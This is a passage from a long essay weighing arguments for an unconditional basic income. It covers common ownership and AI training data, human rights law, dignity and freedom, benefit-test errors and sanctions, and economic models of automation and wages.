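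Van Donselaar would allow the surfer a basic income on other grounds. He says he would support one in Bangladesh if it were feasible and could end sweatshops and child labour, even if it also supported a thousand surfers. They would not deserve the payment, but excluding them might not be worth the trouble. Barry takes much the same view, which is easier to defend than the claim that surfers are collecting rent on their own property. But this view makes the payment depend on its results, so it gives people less security than a right would.

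### A right to use or a right to the proceeds

Ownership is a bundle of rights, and people can hold some of them without the others. Roman law distinguished the right to use a thing (*usus*), the right to its proceeds (*fructus*) and the right to dispose of it (*abusus*). In *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?* (2025), Allègre argues that an equal share of external assets should give people the right to use them but not to receive their proceeds.

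His comparison is a tennis court that belongs to the residents of a block of flats. Each resident can play on it, but someone who hates tennis can't rent out her hours to strangers and keep the money. On the island, Lazy could farm his share whenever he liked, but if he chose not to, he would have to let Crazy farm it for free. The result is the same as van Donselaar's division of the land into eight plots and two.

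Van Parijs leaves out one part of ownership. He would not let recipients of his basic income sell their future payments or borrow against them, partly to protect recipients from their own mistakes. Since he does not insist on full ownership, he needs a reason for including the right to the proceeds.

A right to use shared resources helps only people who can use them. A woman too ill to leave her bed gains nothing from permission to farm, and neither does a carer with no spare time, but an equal share of the rent would at least buy them some food. Allègre thinks it would be better to support such people according to need, because needs vary with health, household size and housing costs, while an equal dividend does not.

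Common ownership is also compatible with sharing the proceeds. The residents could vote to rent their court to a club and split the money. Similarly, Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Allègre distinguishes this from Van Parijs's proposal because Alaska legally owns its oil and gas, whereas Van Parijs's shares in land and jobs exist only in a thought experiment. The two do differ in law, but Paine objected to the law itself, because it had given private owners something that should have belonged to everyone.

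Widerquist defends the dividend on different grounds. He argues that without modern property law, people could hunt, gather or farm for themselves, so society should compensate them for losing that freedom. Allègre finds this argument sound but not decisive, because a benefit with light conditions might be enough compensation, and the world's population could not all live by gathering anyway. Both points seem right, although a person who owns nothing may fairly ask why the fact that people can't all return to the land should count against her and not against the landowner.

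### Knowledge that nobody living produced

White makes an exception to his rule about things that people produce together. He imagines five people who cooperate on a desert island for ten years and then all die at once. Five newcomers arrive and find the first group's machines. White thinks the newcomers should treat these machines like land, because none of them made the machines and a person who takes an equal share is not free-riding on anyone alive.

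Much human knowledge is also inherited. Nobody living invented writing or calculus, and modern workers produce far more than people in Paine's day largely because they build on what earlier generations discovered. *Universal Basic Income (UBI) Is Your Productivity Dividend*, by the basic income campaigner Scott Santens, argues that no individual earned this growth in productivity, so everyone should share in it.

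Unlike land, however, knowledge needs constant work. An island would still exist if everyone stopped working, but calculus would be lost within a few generations if nobody taught it, and it helps build bridges only when someone uses it. So part of the value of inherited knowledge comes from living teachers and engineers, who can ask for something in return.

Knowledge also lacks the scarcity that gave Lazy his income. Lazy can't farm a plot that Crazy is already farming, and the rent measures what he gives up, whereas an engineer who uses calculus leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Inherited knowledge is a good reason to doubt that anyone has earned all of their income, but we can't use it to work out how large a dividend should be.

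### AI and the common stock of writing and art

The argument from inheritance has become much more popular because AI companies built their models from enormous amounts of other people's writing, pictures and music. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, calls for an unconditional income as a dividend from "our shared technological inheritance". Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* argues that billions of people supplied the material, mostly without payment or consent. According to Hale's *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* (2026), the American senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies.

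It is hard to say how much of an AI model's value comes from this material. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) cites research suggesting that training materials dominate the cost of creating a major model, and concludes that they account for most of its value. A model would be worthless without training data, but it would also be worthless without chips or electricity, and these three inputs cannot each account for most of the value.

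On the island, a price settled a similar question because Crazy and Lazy could not both farm the same plot. An encyclopedia, however, remains available to readers even when many companies train on it. The case for a dividend is therefore strongest when a company uses common material to make something only it can sell, and earns far more than it needed to attract investors. Those extra profits resemble the rent on land. If competition pushed the price of AI down to the cost of running it, users would get the benefit and there would be little rent to share.

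Capita's *The New Commons* supports an AI dividend but says it is unclear whether the common resource is the AI itself, its products or the wealth they generate. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right? (2025)* starts from the same public knowledge but concludes that everyone should have access to AI, much as public libraries give everyone access to books. This is Allègre's right to use, applied to software. Access to AI could help the carer with forms and medical questions, but it would not pay for her groceries.

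### The illustrator's claim and everyone's claim

Campaigners often combine a claim to payment for one's work with a claim to a share of humanity's inheritance, but the two have different grounds. An illustrator whose book covers helped to train an image generator may say that the company owes her a fee for using her work. That claim depends on what she made, and perhaps on how much it was worth to the company. A claim to a share of the inheritance requires no personal contribution, so the surfer and a newborn baby have it as much as she does.

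Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023) mixes the argument from shared resources with an argument from contribution. It tells readers that they are "owed profits for your data", and proposes that companies pay a small fee for each word or pixel their models generate. Scott Santens similarly says that everyone should benefit from AI because everyone contributed to it. This reasoning makes the dividend a reward for contribution, even if it requires very little. People who have never been online would still not qualify, and a prolific novelist could reasonably ask for more than someone who once posted a product review.

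Santens answers that nobody can work out who contributed what to a given output, which is a practical reason for equal payments. The claim is often true of models trained on much of the internet, but it is not true of every model. In the experiment on literary style, researchers fine-tuned models on the complete works of individual authors, so they knew exactly whose writing had changed the models' output.

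According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' use of books for training was fair use, though one said that such copying would often be illegal. The article also reports that an appeals court ruled against a legal search tool in September 2026 without deciding the question for generative AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Authors Alliance reported in November 2026 that the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending.

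Even if creators win a right to payment, it may not protect their livelihoods. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement (2026)* warns that it could harm them instead. For example, payment could persuade artists to supply better material, which would make the models better substitutes for them. An illustrator might then receive a fee for her old covers but lose her remaining commissions. She would receive the fee only if she had kept the rights to the covers, which some publishers buy outright.

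Much of the material has no obvious owner to pay. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) notes that encyclopedias, forums and archives are collaborative, often with no single body that could receive payment for them. The organisations that host them have a more specific complaint, which is that AI companies' automated visits increase their bandwidth bills. They could fairly ask the companies to cover those costs, whatever courts decide about copyright and whether or not anyone receives a dividend.

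The collective claim is also hard to limit to one country. Sanders wants a stake for the American public, and Schneier on Security describes the companies as taking "the work of the American people". But the companies collected writing and pictures from all over the world, and that material draws on centuries of work in many countries. If a surfer in Malibu is owed a share of what humanity has written, so is a farmer in Kenya, and dividing the same money among eight billion people would leave each person with very little.

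## Support owed to people as such: need, dignity and freedom

Someone whose share of the common inheritance comes to a few dollars a month still needs enough to live on. Many people who favour unconditional support therefore base their case on the claim that every person has worth, whatever they produce, rather than on what people own.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that people have equal moral worth. An heir has as much moral worth as anyone else, yet few people conclude from this that the state should send him money. Equal worth plainly rules out enslaving people or leaving them to drown, but the argument needs two more premises to show that the state owes them an income.

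1. Every person has equal moral worth, whatever they produce.
2. Respecting that worth means making sure that everyone has some particular thing.
3. People can rely on having that thing only if they have an unconditional income.
4. So society owes everyone an unconditional income.

Some writers state the second premise in terms of a decent standard of living, others in terms of protection from humiliation or the power to refuse other people's demands. This choice largely determines how hard the third premise is to defend.

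### The right to an adequate standard of living

Article 25 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being, including food, clothing, housing and medical care, without requiring them to earn it. The same sentence adds a right to security in unemployment, sickness, disability, old age or other loss of livelihood "in circumstances beyond his control". This second right covers the woman too ill to work but not the surfer, who could get a job.

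The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) turned these rights into treaty law. It now has 172 states as parties, according to OHCHR and ILO's *Right to Social Security* (2025), a guide by the UN's human rights and labour bodies. The surfer can appeal to the treaty's Article 11, which repeats the right to an adequate standard of living without the phrase about circumstances and adds a "fundamental right of everyone to be free from hunger".

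Both texts assume that most people will live by working. The Declaration includes a right to work, to choose one's employment freely, and to earn enough for "an existence worthy of human dignity", with other social protection if wages fall short. The Covenant protects the opportunity to make a living by work that a person "freely chooses or accepts". Unlike the Soviet constitution of 1918, neither text makes work a duty. The Declaration mentions duties to the community but does not specify them.

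Both texts guarantee a level of living, but governments may choose how to provide it, so neither text requires a UBI. Under the Covenant, each state must work towards the full set of rights "to the maximum of its available resources", so a poor country can comply while paying much less than a rich one. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors the Covenant, and its official interpretation, *General Comment No. 19* (2008), accepts social insurance, universal payments and aid targeted at people in need. It allows conditions if they are "reasonable, proportionate and transparent", and it describes unemployment benefits as cover for people who cannot get or keep suitable work. A government could therefore honour the right by paying the ill woman a disability benefit and offering the surfer a decent job.

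The surfer's case depends on what counts as need. In one sense he needs food as much as anyone, but he does not need other people to supply it while he can earn it himself. If he turns down the job and is starving, his need is a good reason to feed him, as Elizabeth Anderson came to accept, but a meal and a bed would be enough. The argument from need therefore gives him a claim to rescue, but not the full claim to support that it gives the ill woman.

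### Having to prove that one is useless

A person can get enough to eat and still suffer from the way she gets it. In a 1998 article, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff used the term "shameful revelation" for the experience of a man who claims unemployment benefit while jobs are plentiful. To qualify, he must persuade an official, and himself, that nobody wants to hire him. Similarly, the ill woman may have to tell a stranger that she can't wash without help, and the illustrator has to document that publishers no longer want her drawings.

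Defenders of the dignity argument say that a state should not make people degrade themselves to get food. De Schutter (2022), writing as the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, complains in *Non-take-up of rights in the context of social protection* that excessive targeting makes social workers into gatekeepers whose task is to keep out "undeserving" applicants. With an unconditional income, claimants would not have to prove that they are useful or unable to work.

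But a state that paid no benefits would also avoid humiliating claimants, so the argument from humiliation works only if people already have a claim to support on some other ground. Tests also don't always degrade people. Taxpayers report their incomes every year, and patients undress for doctors. Disclosure is much worse when people have to make it to someone who suspects them of lying and can cut off their money. Governments could remove much of the harm by accepting a letter from a claimant's own doctor, training officials to be courteous, and deciding appeals quickly.

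A flat payment would not free her from tests altogether. If her illness meant she needed paid help or extra heating, somebody would still have to confirm that she qualified for more than the standard amount. She would at least have an income while they decided.

The surfer has much less to complain about, because he is healthy and can say whether he is looking for work without revealing anything shameful. Concern for dignity would justify paying him only if the state dropped the test to spare other people from shameful disclosures.

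### The power to say no

Karl Widerquist bases his own argument for a basic income on freedom. In a 2011 essay that he and colleagues reprinted, he distinguishes freedom that comes in degrees from the status of a free person, which a slave or a serf lacks. He thinks a free person can cooperate with others who are willing, and can also refuse to.

1. Free people have the power, and not merely the legal right, to refuse to work for others.
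2. People do not have that power if others control everything they need to survive.
3. Most people today can get food and shelter only by meeting conditions that employers, clients or governments set.
4. So a free society must give everyone unconditional access to enough to live on, which in a modern market economy is best done with cash.

Philippe Van Parijs argues for the highest basic income a society can sustain, which could fall short of basic needs. Under Karl Widerquist's proposal, the payment must cover those needs, because a woman who receives half her rent still has to take whatever job she can find before the rent is due.

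One objection is that people must work to survive even without employers. A farmer alone on an island must dig or starve, and nobody would call him a serf. Widerquist answers that the farmer works all day for his own purposes, while an employee serves someone else's purposes to pay for her own. He sees nothing wrong with wage work if the worker could have refused it.

The strength of this argument depends on how many employers a person can choose from. Someone with twenty decent offers must still work for somebody, but no single employer has much power over her. Widerquist would say she is still unfree, because the law lets property owners as a group compel her to serve one of them. It is reasonable to want an alternative to all twenty employers, but the comparison with serfdom is strained, because a serf could not leave his lord.

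Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, discusses that kind of power in a 2007 essay in the same anthology. He argues that people are unfree whenever others could interfere with them at will and get away with it, even if they never do. A wife who depends on her husband's money may spend her life obeying limits he has never had to enforce. In a slump, a worker puts up with petty abuse because the employer can easily replace her. Either could leave if she had an income to fall back on. Pettit accepts that trade unions and maintenance laws help too, but thinks they are less effective.

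Pettit also wants people to avoid having to beg favours of "the counter-clerk". A benefit that depends on an official's judgement may free a woman from her husband but put her in the official's power. He would pay everyone, including the rich, partly because voters are less likely to cut a payment they receive themselves. People who lived on the payment would also not have to present themselves as a separate class.

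The ill woman depends on relatives, carers and officials, and an income that none of them can withdraw gives her some protection from all three. Pettit's argument therefore applies well to her, even though the power to turn down a job does little for her when nobody is offering her one. It also applies to the surfer, although he needs the protection less if he can easily change employers.

Widerquist's argument also covers both of them, but his view of a basic income as compensation for lost access to land fits the surfer better. With that access, the surfer might be able to live by fishing. The ill woman could not live off the land even if no one stopped her, so her income has to be justified by a duty to help her.

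Freedom is thus the only one of these three grounds that directly supports a regular income for both people. It is also the most disputed, and Pettit does not try to settle the dispute about contribution. He says at the start that he is assuming it can be solved, along with the problem of too many people leaving work.

### Cheaper benefits and particular goods

The gross cost of a universal basic income makes it look like a more wasteful way to meet need than it is, because a government can recover the payment from better-off people through tax, with the same result as a negative income tax. A basic income causes a more serious problem when it replaces benefits that gave more to people with greater needs.

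Alston (2017), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, cites calculations for Canada. Scrapping existing income programmes would have funded a basic income of only about Can$2,700 to Can$3,600 a year and pushed 1.7 to 1.9 million people below the poverty line. Keeping the programmes and giving everyone an extra Can$1,000 a year would have lifted 719,000 people out of poverty at a net cost of Can$29.2 billion, or roughly Can$41,000 for each person lifted out.

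A UBI of Can$1,000 a year does little to reduce poverty or to give people the power to refuse work. Anyone who cares only about poverty should find its cost absurd. Someone who cares about the power to refuse work could also count the benefit to people above the poverty line, but the payment is too small to let anybody leave a job.

Anderson's objection would apply even if money were plentiful. In a 2001 reply to Van Parijs, which Widerquist and colleagues excerpt, she argues that people owe each other what everyone needs to avoid oppression and live as equal citizens, such as education and health care, but not the means to pursue whatever aims they have. A society should therefore put schools ahead of surfing opportunities, even if some people would rather surf. The highest possible UBI could use up money that schools and clinics need.

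Anderson adds that the same cash buys different people different amounts of freedom. A disabled person may have to spend much of it just to get around. A carer who wants a job must first pay someone to look after her father. Anderson concludes that a universal basic income (UBI) treats the "healthy, egoistic adult" as the normal human being.

The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Parasitic Surfers and the Unconditional Basic Income* (2014) replies that a government could keep extra payments for disability and care alongside a UBI. Anderson had anticipated this reply. She says that in the United States, separate programmes for people with "special" needs tend to be underfunded and stigmatising, and she contrasts Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, with Medicare, which mainly serves the old. Her argument gives good reason to worry about what a legislature would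 do after introducing a UBI, but it does not show that the two kinds of payment are incompatible.

Anderson's main point is very effective against Van Parijs. Widerquist agrees that "real freedom" is too broad to tell us whether to give people cash, roads or a guaranteed job. The point is weaker against a basic income that covers only food and shelter, which are particular goods that Anderson also thinks people need. The remaining disagreement is about whether to provide these goods directly or give people cash to buy them. A hostel bed meets the need for shelter but comes with a manager's rules, while someone with money can choose another landlord. Anderson said that evidence could change her mind about a UBI.

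### Who has to provide it

Unlike a right not to be hit, which only requires other people to refrain from hitting, a right to an income requires someone to produce the food and other goods that the income buys. The United Nations covenant gives this duty to states, but states get most of their money from taxpayers, who may ask why they should have to provide the support.

The case for supporting the ill woman is easy to make, because nearly everyone accepts a duty to help people who cannot help themselves, at least when the cost to each helper is modest. The surfer can't appeal to that duty, so he would have to rely on his claim to a share of common resources.

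Widerquist argues that property owners owe support to others as compensation for their lost access to resources. His argument is persuasive for a tax on land, but less so for a tax on the wages of a nurse who owns almost no property.

Pettit thinks the tax would not put the taxpayer under the state's domination, provided that citizens control the decision through fair procedures. If a smoker lets a friend hide his cigarettes, the friend interferes with him but does not dominate him. An outvoted taxpayer may feel that, unlike the smoker, he never agreed to the interference. Pettit replies that the people as a whole exercise the control, so the taxpayer need not consent individually. At most, this shows that a democracy may levy the tax, and we still need a reason to think it should.

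Widerquist also accepts that society must keep the income sustainable, so each person's power to live without working depends on many others choosing to work.

### When tests go wrong

Someone could reject all these arguments and still oppose contribution tests because officials make mistakes. Officials may deny support to someone who meets the rules (a wrongful refusal) or pay someone who does not (a wrongful award). Non-take-up is when eligible people go without support for any reason. Some are wrongly refused, but many never apply.

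Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit for those who cannot find or do suitable work, and 800 of them qualify. The eligibility test gives the wrong answer for 10% of those who qualify and 10% of those who don't.

| Claimants | Paid | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Not eligible | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Officials would wrongly refuse 80 people and wrongly pay 20. Nearly a third of refusals would be mistakes, compared with less than 3% of awards. This happens even though the test is equally accurate for eligible and ineligible claimants, because most claimants are eligible.

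Dropping the test would mean paying the 80 people wrongly refused, but also the 180 whom officials had correctly turned away. If those are the only people affected, dropping it is better when one wrongful refusal is more than 2.25 times as bad as one wrongful award. That condition seems easy to meet when refusal means going hungry and an award costs each taxpayer a few cents. A defender of reciprocity may still object that this pays everyone the test was right to exclude and merely stops counting those awards as wrongful.

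If another 400 eligible people never applied, 480 of the 1,200 eligible, or 40%, would get nothing. Improving the officials' accuracy would help only 80 of them. An automatic payment to everyone could reach the 400 who never applied. It would also reach every ineligible person who had not applied, so the 2.25 figure would no longer hold.

### How many people go without

The 40% in the example is plausible. Eurofound's *Social protection 2.0* (2024), a study by an EU research agency, found no member state where more than 80% of people entitled to minimum income benefits receive them. EAPN (2025), a European network of anti-poverty groups, puts the share who miss out at 30% to 50%. Some people don't claim because they don't know about a benefit, can't face the forms or feel ashamed. Others wrongly think they are ineligible. The Independent reported an estimate that 280,000 to 390,000 people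 in the UK did not apply for Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, early in the pandemic for this reason.

Simple benefits can reach far more of the people eligible for them. According to De Schutter, only 3% to 4% of eligible recipients missed out on British child benefit in 2012–2013, while more than half of those eligible for means-tested benefits in Germany missed out between 2005 and 2014.

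However, figures on who receives help can be misleading. Writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Frey distinguishes take-up (the share of entitled people who enrol) from coverage (the share of people in need who get help). For example, the main US family cash assistance programme covers only 21 of every 100 poor families, but some of the others are not entitled to it.

The poorest people may also be more likely to receive benefits than the averages suggest. Lee and Handscomb (2024), in *How Reliable Are Social Safety Nets in Situations of Acute Economic Need*, looked at people living alone, out of work and in the lowest tenth of incomes. In Australia, France and the UK, more than four in five reported receiving a minimum-income benefit. These people have the most to gain from claiming, which probably explains some of the difference.

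Much of this evidence concerns means tests rather than contribution tests. Eurofound found that officials often reject around 30% of applications, usually because of the applicant's income or assets, or because documents are inadequate. A benefit with no work requirement could still have all those problems. The evidence therefore supports automatic payment and simple rules more directly than it supports paying people who won't work.

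### What sanctions do

Sanctions, which cut or stop payments to people who break the rules, are evidence of how contribution tests work in practice. According to Eurofound, authorities typically sanction 1% to 6% of recipients a year for not meeting requirements such as attending training. The threat of sanctions affects many more people.

Some governments have recently made their benefit rules stricter. De Schutter (2025), in *Far-right populism and the future of social protection*, reports that since 2024 France has required recipients of its minimum income to do at least 15 hours of activities a week. In March 2024, Germany again allowed officials to withhold a jobseeker's entire benefit for two months, with discretion in cases of exceptional hardship.

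De Schutter opposes such rules but accepts that they do seem to move people from benefits into work faster, which counts in their favour. He also cites evidence that they push people into poor jobs, and that British programmes since 2010 had little effect on employment while worsening depression and anxiety, particularly among parents of preschool children. In the UK, officials were more likely to sanction people with little work experience or practical obstacles such as having no car. This suggests that the penalty often falls on people who find the rules hard to follow, while the surfer, who is fit and could fill in a job-search diary, might escape it.

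Under international labour standards, a government may stop someone's unemployment benefit for refusing a job only if the job is suitable, given its pay, the journey to work and the person's skills. An official still has to decide whether the job is suitable, and can get it wrong.

Errors can also do great harm after a payment has started. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused 26,000 parents of benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019 and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme pursued many people for debts that never existed.

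Having to repay even a genuine overpayment can ruin the person who received it. In the UK, someone who cared for another person for more than 35 hours a week could claim £81.90 a week, but lost all of it for any week in which they earned even £1 over £151. They might not find out until the bill arrived. The government made more than 134,000 families repay £250 million, an average of nearly £1,900 each, because carers had not known about the limit.

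## How automation changes the argument

A work test assumes that claimants can find work. If machines did most jobs, officials could hardly withdraw support from people for not having a job. Many people treat the prospect of such automation as the main reason for a universal basic income. Nieswandt calls their reasoning the "UBI-after-work argument".

1. Automation will make most human work superfluous.
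2. Society should support the workers it no longer needs.
3. So society should use some of the gains from automation to fund a UBI.

She rejects the first premise.

### More shoes

In Nieswandt's example of a shoe factory, robots double what the 100 workers can make in a day. The owner could halve everyone's shift without cutting their pay, but this would save nothing on wages. Dismissing 50 workers would halve the labour cost of each pair. Keeping all 100 on full shifts would also halve it, and the owner would earn the larger margin on twice as many shoes, so the owner makes more shoes as long as they sell.

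Workers who owned the factory could not choose shorter shifts either. If they worked four hours for a full day's pay, their labour costs per unit would be twice their rivals', who would soon drive them out of business. Nieswandt concludes that only a law binding every producer can turn higher productivity into free time, and she credits the eight-hour day to strikes and unions. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes thought farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter as much human effort within his lifetime. American workers have become about five times as productive since 1947, yet most employees still report working forty hours a week or more.

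The argument is weakest in assuming that the extra shoes will sell. When every factory doubles its output, the price falls, and the industry keeps its workers only if people then buy about twice as many pairs. Nieswandt accepts that an owner facing a saturated market would dismiss workers. By her figures, 60% of the French population worked in agriculture in 1800, and 3% do today. France avoided mass unemployment because other industries had work that only people could do.

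AI might take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Nieswandt called this speculative, citing a 2019 article that reported a consensus among researchers that trained neural networks would be limited to narrow and highly repetitive tasks. That view is now out of date. Vigil notes in *Basically intelligent* that such networks write code and academic essays, evaluate legal documents and diagnose skin conditions. They may still be too expensive or too clumsy for many jobs, but nobody can now dismiss the first premise on the ground that AI is narrow.

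### Excusing people who cannot work

Nieswandt also objects that the argument leaves the ordinary view of merit unchanged, and this objection does not depend on what AI can do. Owners would keep all the income from their machines, and other people would get support only because they could not work.

Under this argument, the surfer therefore has no claim to support while he could get a job, and the illustrator has one only because she has lost her job. If demand for human labour recovered, both would have to go back to work or lose their claim.

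### Whether wages will fall

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. In the United States it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, according to Autor and Kausik's *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Average wages can rise even as the labour share falls, because the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is 60. If automation raises output per worker to 150 and cuts the labour share to 50%, the average wage rises to 75.

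Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that produces the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, so more automation should raise wages. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

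Autor and Kausik's data end in 2021 at the latest, before the recent advances in AI, and their estimates for the other eleven countries are much less precise. They also warn that wages would fall if the labour share were shrinking because firms had gained market power. An average can also rise while many workers gain nothing. In *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, Nye (2020) cites figures that put American real hourly wages at $23.68 in 1973 and $22.65 in 2018. Autor and Kausik's measure includes benefits and the pay of top earners, which probably explains part of the difference.

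*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero as the stock of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any kind of work, grows without limit. But its own production function does not give that result. In a simple version, output is (√*L* + √*K*)², where *L* is human labour and *K* is AI capital. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage, which equals the extra output per unit of labour from a small increase in labour, is 2. With 100 units of AI capital, output is 121 and the wage is 11. The labour share falls from 50% to 9%, as Autor and Kausik would expect, but workers earn 5.5 times as much.

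*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) has a similar problem. In its equation, human wages rise as firms add AI workers, and the last few human workers would earn very high pay. But the paper assumes that firms replace people altogether and sets the wage at zero.

Wages can still collapse if machines are perfect substitutes for people and the supply of something else that production needs, such as land, is fixed. Suppose output is √(*T* × *N*), where *T* is land and *N* is the number of workers, human or machine. With 100 units of land and 100 people, output is 100, of which workers get 50 and landowners get 50. If firms add 9,900 machines, output rises tenfold to 1,000. Landowners then get 500 and the owners of the machines get 495, which leaves 5 for the 100 people, a tenth of what they earned before.

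Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that once a machine can do someone's job, no employer will pay the person more than the machine costs. They call labour economically redundant when the machine's cost falls below what a person needs to survive. If replacing one worker cost $1 billion and the cost halved every two years, it would fall to $1,000 in about forty years.

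Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, expects wages to hold up better, even if AI can do everything. Computing power used for one job is unavailable for another, so a worker earns the value of what the computing power needed to do her job could produce elsewhere. If a nurse's job would take 50 units of computing power, and each could otherwise produce one unit of goods, she earns 50 units of goods. Restrepo calculates that average wages would be higher than before AGI. But they would stop growing while output continued to grow, so the labour share of income would approach zero and nearly all income would go to the owners of computers.

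This result depends on Restrepo's assumption that the computing power needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. If better software cut the computing power needed to replace the nurse from 50 units to 5, she could earn no more than the value of 5 units. Much of Restrepo's disagreement with Korinek and Juelfs is therefore about how far the cost of replacing a person can fall compared with the price of what that person has to buy.

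Restrepo lists literature and arts and crafts among the kinds of work that might be left to people. In his model, firms leave such work to people because so many are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using a computer. A painter could therefore keep her occupation but not earn enough from it to live on.

Other assumptions lead to a larger share for workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical task can never be automated. If that task has a weight of 0.3 in production, workers continue to receive 30% of all income however many computers there are. In Yango's model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages unless it replaces labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates are based on past experience, and it is unclear whether AI will follow the same pattern.

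### What has happened to jobs

Employment figures do not yet show that most work is becoming unnecessary. *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption to the broader labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Axios blames weak hiring more on sluggish demand, inflation and restructuring than on AI.

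Young workers may be an exception. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that employment had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but only among younger workers, and that the effect on overall unemployment was slight. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026 and says AI may be partly responsible. It also reports that personnel executives see the effects of AI more in jobs that firms merge or never fill than in layoffs. Layoff counts could therefore miss young people who never get a first job because of AI.

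The link to AI is hard to establish either way. Brookings, an American think tank, explains that most studies rank occupations by how much AI is likely to affect them, then compare trends in the more and less affected ones. That method can't easily separate AI's effects from those of anything else that hit the same occupations at the same time, and it can miss changes in what people do within a job. The figures also predate the latest models, so they are weak evidence about the next few years. For now, the first premise is a forecast that a government should take seriously, but the case for supporting people today has to rest on something else.

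### Who should stop working first

If machines make society much richer, it may be best for some people to stop working while others continue. Korinek and Juelfs work out how a planner who wanted the greatest total welfare would divide work and income. As people become richer, extra goods matter less to them, but an extra day of free time is still worth having.

Suppose everyone consumes *c* units of goods a day, an extra unit adds 1/*c* to a person's welfare, and a day's work reduces a person's welfare by 0.5 through lost leisure. The planner would want someone to work only if they could produce more than 0.5*c* in a day. When *c* is 50, the threshold is 25, so a person who can produce 30 should work. Once machines have raised *c* to 200, the threshold is 100, so that person should stop working, but someone who can produce 150 should continue. If *c* rose above 300, the second person should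 stop too.

The least productive workers therefore stop first. Existing welfare systems often do the opposite by pressing people with poor job prospects to take any work they can get. Korinek and Juelfs also allow for people who like their jobs. The planner would let someone who enjoys work enough continue even if the output were worthless, so a painter who has never sold a canvas could go on painting.

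The planner in Korinek and Juelfs's model gives everyone the same income, so the least productive people are better off than the most productive, who have less free time. Defenders of reciprocity would call this exploitation. The planner can also ignore incentives, as Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge. A real engineer who received the same income whether or not she worked might well stay at home too. The model's result is a strong reason not to force people into work that produces almost nothing, but it does not show that anyone has a right to an income, because a planner who cared only about total welfare would withdraw the payment whenever that raised the total.

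### The duty to contribute

Defenders of reciprocity say that people should contribute if they can. An illustrator who applies for fifty jobs and gets none has not refused to contribute, so this argument does not justify denying her support. John Rawls's argument for denying support to people who choose to surf all day does not apply to her either, because it assumes that work is available.

People may still need help when jobs are scarce. A defender of reciprocity could ask an unemployed man to drive pensioners to hospital, for example. The duty to contribute weakens much more if machines do the useful work too. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, define work as activity that meets other people's needs, paid or not. If robots can build all the houses anyone wants, a person who builds one by hand is playing a game rather than working. Althorpe and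 Finneron-Burns argue that contributing matters to justice because people depend on each other, so it would matter less if they no longer did. A government that still demanded output would fill warehouses with things nobody needed, as the Dutch government did with paintings.

Someone could reply that people owe willingness to work, as in the letter to Thessalonica, rather than output. On that view, automation does not strengthen the surfer's claim to support, because he would turn down useful work if anybody offered it. But if nobody offers him any, officials cannot distinguish him from a neighbour who would have accepted. They would have to invent tasks just to test people's willingness, or pay both.

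### Who pays for the surfer

The charge of exploitation depends on where the money comes from. For example, an economy might pay out 25 in unconditional incomes both before and after automation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Payments of 25 as a share of wages | 42% | 62.5% |
| Payments of 25 as a share of capital income | 62.5% | 16% |

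Before automation, a tax on wages would take 42% of workers' pay, and they could fairly say that they were supporting people who chose not to work. After automation, a 16% tax on capital income could raise the same amount without taxing wages. The owners of machines would then be supporting the surfer, and some of them do no more work than he does.

To get this result, the government has to tax capital income instead of wages. If it kept taxing wages, the rate would rise to 62.5%, because total wages have fallen to 40. The payment in the example stays at 25 while output doubles, so the people who live on it fall behind everyone else. Raising the payment to 50 would take 31% of capital income, which is still lower than the original tax rate on wages.

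Some owners of capital worked for it. A retired nurse may depend on shares that her pension fund bought with her earnings, and she can object to supporting the surfer just as she could when she was working. A tax on capital can also reduce wages if it discourages investment that would have made workers more productive. The charge of exploitation therefore weakens more when the money comes from inheritances or windfalls than when it comes from people's savings.

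### Rent from land and machines

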